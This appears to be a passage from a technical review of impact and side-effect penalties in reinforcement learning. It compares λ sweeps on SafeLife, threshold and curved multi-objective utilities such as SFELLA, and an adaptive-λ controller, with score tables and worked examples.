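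Weights & Biases' *Tuning Safety Penalties in Reinforcement Learning* describes a later sweep of λ on SafeLife. In pattern removal, small values of λ made little difference. Above about 0.35, performance dropped quickly as λ rose. Side effects fell to near zero at somewhat higher values because the agent gave up the task, but in between, both performance and safety were poor. If the penalty measured side effects the same way as the benchmark, an exactly optimal agent would never do worse on both than another policy could. The poor results must therefore come from imperfect training, a mismatch between the two measures, or both.

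In pattern creation, every agent in the later sweep scored worse overall than an agent that did nothing. In navigation, larger penalties tended to reduce side effects this time, but no agent reliably learned to take the yellow route.

A better baseline would fix the spawner problem but not every mismatch between measured impact and harm. Lindner and colleagues describe a chemical plant whose controller is penalized for the mass of waste it releases. Suppose two reactions are equally productive, but one releases 1 kg of poison and the other releases 2 kg of oxygen. Any positive λ makes the controller prefer the poison, and raising λ strengthens that preference until λ is high enough that the plant shuts down.

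### Thresholds and curved penalties

Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2021) replace the weighted sum with a threshold in *Potential-based multiobjective reinforcement learning approaches to low-impact agents for AI safety*. They keep task and impact as separate objectives, and the agent first keeps impact within an acceptable level, then maximises task return. Their impact reward is the change in a measure of disturbance at each step, so a temporary disturbance, such as a robot opening a door and closing it again, leaves no net penalty.

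*Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making* (Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas, 2022) compared this threshold agent with agents that use a linear sum or one of several curved utilities. In the breakable-bottles task, the agent delivers two bottles. It can carry both at once, but it may then drop one, and a dropped bottle breaks. In another task it should close doors behind it, and in a third it should not push a box into a corner. The performance score subtracts the lasting damage, but the agent never receives this score.

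They also multiplied the impact reward by five different factors. For the linear agent, which otherwise weights task and impact equally, this amounts to a sweep of λ. These are its scores after training:

| λ | Breakable bottles | Doors | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 26.4 | 25 | −4 |
| 0.1 | 27.5 | 25 | −4 |
| 1 | 27.4 | 25 | −4 |
| 10 | 35.8 | 43 | −4 |
| 100 | 36.0 | 43 | 40 |

The doors and box scores each change once, between neighbouring settings of λ. They change at different weights, so at λ = 10 the agent closes its doors but still pushes the box into the corner. The agent used exact tables for a tiny world, so the differences between tasks are not caused by using a large network.

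At the original scale, where the linear agent did badly on all three tasks, the threshold agent scored 36, 43 and 40. However, its threshold also depends on the scale of the rewards. When the impact reward was divided by 100, its scores fell to 17.3, 25 and −4. It also sometimes stalled during training on the bottles task because, while it was still exploring, every action that would finish the task carried too much risk of exceeding the threshold.

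SFELLA, the utility function Smith and colleagues prefer, always gives every objective some influence. It turns a gain of x into ln(1 + x) and a loss of x into 1 − eˣ, so losses of 1, 2 and 3 count as about −1.7, −6.4 and −19. During training on the bottles task, SFELLA averaged 6.5, compared with 1.8 for the threshold agent and 1.5 for the linear one. After training, it matched the threshold agent on bottles and doors but scored only 4.4 on the box task. SFELLA learned faster on some tasks, but the scale still had to be set.

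A curved penalty can still have an adjustable weight. Another of their utilities squares the impact. If the vase robot maximises return minus λ times squared impact, its three plans score 10 − 64λ, 7 − 4λ and 0. The detour is best from λ = 0.05 to 1.75, a 35-fold range, compared with a sevenfold range under the original penalty. An operator would more easily find a weight that produces the detour, although impact would still drop abruptly from 8 to 2 at λ = 0.05.

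Nonlinear action selection is also sensitive to estimation errors. If the impact limit is 2 and the estimate for one action fluctuates between 1.9 and 2.1, the action keeps switching between acceptable and unacceptable. Vamplew and colleagues found that noisy estimates cause problems for this kind of selection. Ding, Vamplew and colleagues later examined how much such noise contributes to these methods' poor results when outcomes are random (*An empirical investigation of value-based multi-objective reinforcement learning for stochastic environments*).

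### What carries over from costs and hazards

Overman and Bayati's system is the closest to an agent with an adjustable impact weight. At each step, it scores several candidate actions, subtracts λ times a penalty modelled on attainable utility preservation, and picks the action with the highest result. It raises λ after harm and lowers it otherwise, much like the running tally in Calvo-Fullana and colleagues' method. Unlike that method, it doesn't feed λ into a network, so it needs no training over different weights.

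In one test, an agent crossed a grid inhabited by eight species, which were plentiful in summer and scarce in winter. With λ fixed at 0.2, the agent did more harm in a summer run of 70 steps than an agent that adjusted λ (88 compared with 61). In a winter run it did less harm (19 compared with 55) but visited fewer cells (19 compared with 36). When both agents did harm on about 23% of steps, the adjusting agent earned more reward (70 compared with 62). A setting fixed by an operator would likewise become outdated as the seasons changed.

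Because this controller reacts to observed harm, it can partly compensate for a poor impact measure. It could still fail on SafeLife's removal levels with spawners, where raising λ to 0.5 increases the damage. The controller would then keep raising λ until the agent stopped working, at around 1.5.

The rest of the evidence on adjustable caution comes from penalties for running costs, for hazards such as ghosts and lava, and for departing from past behaviour. Results that do not depend on what the penalty measures should also hold for impact penalties. As long as the penalty does not depend on λ, an optimal agent's best score is convex in λ, its measured impact never rises as λ increases, and its behaviour can jump at a breakpoint. The rescaling that stops cost objectives from vanishing when the algorithm relabels data should also work for impact penalties.

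The evidence for gradual change is less likely to carry over to side-effect penalties. LION's policy can depart slightly from the old controller, but a robot either breaks a vase or doesn't. The mood-conditioned agent's collisions fell as λ rose, and in Pac-Mind++ a collision is itself the harm. With an impact penalty, a lower penalty does not necessarily mean less harm. The measure may also become less accurate in a new house, where the robot may misjudge what it can still achieve.

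A developer of such an agent should therefore plot two curves against λ, one for the penalty used in training and one for damage measured independently. The independent measure must not be used in training. Wainwright and Eckersley kept their benchmark separate because an agent trained on it could avoid the damage the benchmark measures without learning to avoid side effects in general.
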